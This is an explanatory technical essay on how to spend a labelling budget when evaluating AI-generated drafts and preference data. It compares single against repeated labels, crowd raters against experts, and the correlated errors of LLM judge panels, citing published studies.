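A short calculation in *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows why. Voting among three raters multiplies 1 − 2ρ by 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is never more than 1.5. To make up for having a third as many items, the factor would have to be √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt prove that larger votes fall short too. Their theorem is about finding the better of two classifiers on a test set, which is the same problem as choosing between two fixed policies. The theorem holds for large enough budgets, and a computer search over nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

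Collecting two labels and asking for a third only if they disagree gives the same verdicts as a vote of three, but uses 2 + 2ρ(1 − ρ) labels on average, or 2.32 at ρ = 0.2. This lowers the factor from 4.8 to 3.7, which is still more than the 2.8 for labelling each item once.

### When items cost money too

An AI agent may have to work for hours to produce a draft that can be judged. If preparing an item takes as much effort as c labels, the total effort needed for a given accuracy with k labels per item is proportional to (c + k)/(1 − 2ρₖ)². At ρ = 0.2 and c = 5, this is 16.7 with one label per item and 12.8 with either three or five, so repeated labelling now reduces the total effort. With seven labels, it rises to 13.8.

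There is a handy formula for the best number of labels if the learner averages the k corrected losses instead of taking a vote, which costs about the same. When two policies are nearly equally good, the best k is roughly

2√(cρ(1 − ρ))/(1 − 2ρ)

For c = 5, this gives 3 labels at ρ = 0.2 and 11 at ρ = 0.4. If the formula gives less than 1, one label is best.

For a deployed model, drafts are a by-product of serving users, so c is close to zero. But if only 10,000 drafts arrive and the developer has money left after labelling each one once, it can only buy repeat labels. Three labels per draft lower the regret bound from 715 to 542, and five lower it to 485, compared with 429 if every label were correct. If 30,000 drafts arrive, labelling each one once gives a bound of 4.1% per round, which is better than the 5.4% from labelling 10,000 drafts three times each.

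### A cheap crowd or an expensive expert?

Raters also differ in quality and price. Van Rooyen and Williamson derive a buying rule from their upper bound. The buyer multiplies each source's price by the square of the largest corrected loss its labels can produce, and buys first from the source with the lowest product. When the loss counts errors, the largest corrected loss is (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

Suppose a crowd rater with ρ = 0.3 charges 1 per label and an expert with ρ = 0.05 charges 4. The products are 3.1 and 4.5, so the crowd rater is the better choice under the rule. But four crowd labels, which cost the same as one expert label, are equivalent to 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 correct labels, while the expert label is equivalent to 0.81.

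The rule goes wrong here because it depends on where the loss scale starts. Counting a success as −1/2 and an error as +1/2, instead of 0 and 1, leaves regret unchanged but makes the largest corrected loss 1/(2(1 − 2ρ)). This tightens the bound, and the products become 1.56 for the crowd and 1.23 for the expert. By the tighter bound, the expert is worth up to about five times the crowd rater's price. Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound suggests ranking raters by (1 − 2ρ)/price instead, which makes the expert worth only up to 2.25 times the crowd rater's price. The lower bound is loose for large sets of policies, so five is probably the better guide.

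The cost of producing each item also favours the expert. When an expert label costs 8, the crowd is cheaper if drafts are free. If each draft costs 2, the expert costs 12.3 and the best crowd vote, which uses five raters, costs 15.4 for the same accuracy.

### What happened in experiments

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, ran the most direct comparison on real disagreements. They used 12,000 labels for each of four language tasks and trained three models of very different sizes. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times. Average accuracy was 81.5% with single labels and 80.4% with triple labels on detecting offensive language, and 58.7% and 56.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once and spending the other 2,000 labels on the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst. This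 raised accuracy very slightly over single labels, to 81.6% and 59.1%.

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) recommend one label per item when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time (ρ ≤ 0.175), which seems to limit this advice. The threshold seems to come from their method of proof. Their error bound for single labels grows like 1/(1 − 2ρ)², while the bound for a corrected loss would grow only like 1/(1 − 2ρ), so their analysis makes single labels look worse than necessary.

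The paper's experiments also favoured labelling each item once. One test used 50,000 small images in ten classes. Only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed, so about 72% of labels were wrong, yet one label per image was still best for a fixed budget. It was also best on a larger image collection with simulated workers, and on another collection with 35,000 real labels.

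Whether it helped to label each image several times depended on how Khetan and colleagues estimated the workers' reliability. The standard method compares workers with each other, and with one label per image it rates every worker as perfect. Its results improved when each image had five labels instead of one. Their own method instead trains a model on the raw labels, compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions, and retrains the model with more weight on the reliable workers.

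The evidence for repeated labelling comes mostly from learners that handle noise badly. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) flipped labels at random in 12 datasets and trained decision trees. On a dataset of mushrooms with ρ = 0.4, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones, even though the new examples themselves were free. With ρ = 0.2 and 50 examples, labelling new ones worked better. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) likewise found that repeats mattered more as they added noise to images of handwritten digits. The budget rule assumes that a learner can average out wrong labels over many items. A learner that fits the wrong labels, or that has stopped improving, may gain more from cleaner labels.

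When each example cost as much as three labels and ρ was 0.4, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The budget rule also favours five labels, with a cost of 60 compared with 100 for one label.

They got more from repeated labels by choosing which examples to relabel. Starting with three labels per example at ρ = 0.4, they compared ways of allocating further labels. Spreading them evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Concentrating them on examples where both the labels and the model's prediction were uncertain gave 79.5%. Picking the examples with the most mixed labels worked poorly. That strategy passes over examples with three matching labels, although at ρ = 0.4 those labels are wrong 23% of the time if both classes are equally common. It also favours an example with 600 positive labels and 400 negative ones,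 whose true label is almost certain.

### When a vote repairs the loss

Repeated labelling can also make a surrogate loss work when it fails on single labels. In Long and Servedio's four-draft example, a linear model trained with the logistic loss at ρ = 0.2 withholds both borderline drafts, however many single labels it gets. With a vote of three labels per draft, those drafts still score about −0.03. With a vote of five, they score about 0.06, and the model sends all four. A suitable corrected loss could achieve the same result with single labels if the developer knew ρ.

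Cheng and Duchi (2025) make this argument in general in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. They prove that for one way of ranking three or more items, no convex loss on single pairwise comparisons reliably leads to the right ranking. Squared loss reliably does so if the developer first pools at least as many comparisons per case as there are items. Unlike the budget rule, their result concerns what the learner converges to, so collecting more single labels wouldn't fix the problem.

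### Preference data

Labelling each comparison once seems to be normal in RLHF. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four judgments per comparison, but draws one at random for training, to imitate typical practice. It uses the majority vote only for evaluation.

Even so, more labels don't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which puts the price of a human-annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70, reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved its reward model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the model, so it hadn't reached its limit. Independent label flips would only have slowed its learning, so the uncurated pairs probably had errors of another kind or taught the model little new.

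*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) varied the price of low-quality labels on yes-or-no language tasks. With one of its training methods and a budget of $17, accuracy was 69% when these labels cost one cent each and 50% when they cost 50 cents. With a budget of $4,097, accuracy was 86% at either price. If the labelling errors were independent random flips, cheap labels that are good value on a small budget should stay good value on a large one. Errors that recur on the same sort of question would explain why the lower price gave no advantage on the larger budget.

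A developer can also put the extra effort into choosing what to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs in which the preferred answer is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more pairs when labels are easy to get. It estimates that finding the best candidate takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Eight candidates require three rounds and seven comparisons, so if people make all the comparisons, a larger N may not save any labels.

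### Repeats as a measuring instrument

Dorner and Hardt still advise labelling a small sample several times before starting. Single labels don't show how often raters disagree. Having a second rater label the same 500 drafts as the first takes only 500 extra labels. At ρ = 0.2, their agreement rate then gives an estimate of ρ with a typical error of about 0.017, provided that they err independently.

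A pilot can also show whether flip rates vary. In the earlier example, half of the drafts were clear (ρ = 0.05) and half were hard (ρ = 0.45), and the worse policy, A, looked better than B. If the developer can tell the two groups apart, two labels per draft are enough to reveal the difference in flip rates, since raters agree on 90.5% of clear drafts and 50.5% of hard ones.

If good and bad drafts are equally common and the developer can't tell which drafts have higher flip rates, two or three labels per draft show only how often pairs of raters agree on average. Five labels can also show that flip rates differ between drafts. In this example, all five raters agree on 42% of drafts. If every draft had the same flip rate and pairs of raters agreed just as often, all five would agree on only 37%. With 500 drafts, that gap is a little over twice its typical error.

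Dorner and Hardt's theorem excludes cases like this one, where labels are less accurate on the drafts that the better policy gets right. Voting can then correct a wrong ranking, but it may take many votes, and here B ranks above A only with at least 19 labels per draft. Adjusting each label for its draft's flip rate would work with one label per draft, which is a good reason to use some of the budget to measure those rates.

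### Errors that survive every vote

This arithmetic assumes that raters err independently. Suppose instead that they share a false belief that makes them all wrong on 10% of drafts, and that they err independently on the rest, with an overall flip rate of 0.2. A vote of three lowers the flip rate to 0.13 and a vote of five to 0.11, but no number of votes brings it below 0.10. The extra labels don't reveal the shared error either, because the raters all agree on the drafts it affects.

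Panels of language models come close to this case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and adding more judges like them could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced almost none. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

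Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Several of the models are also old now. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and 3.4 on a set of preference data.

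More votes from the same crowd won't reveal an error the crowd shares, so the developer needs a judgment from someone who doesn't share it, or an outside check such as running the code. If the crowd's majority is wrong on 10% of drafts, an expert who judges those drafts correctly and rechecks 50 drafts at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake.
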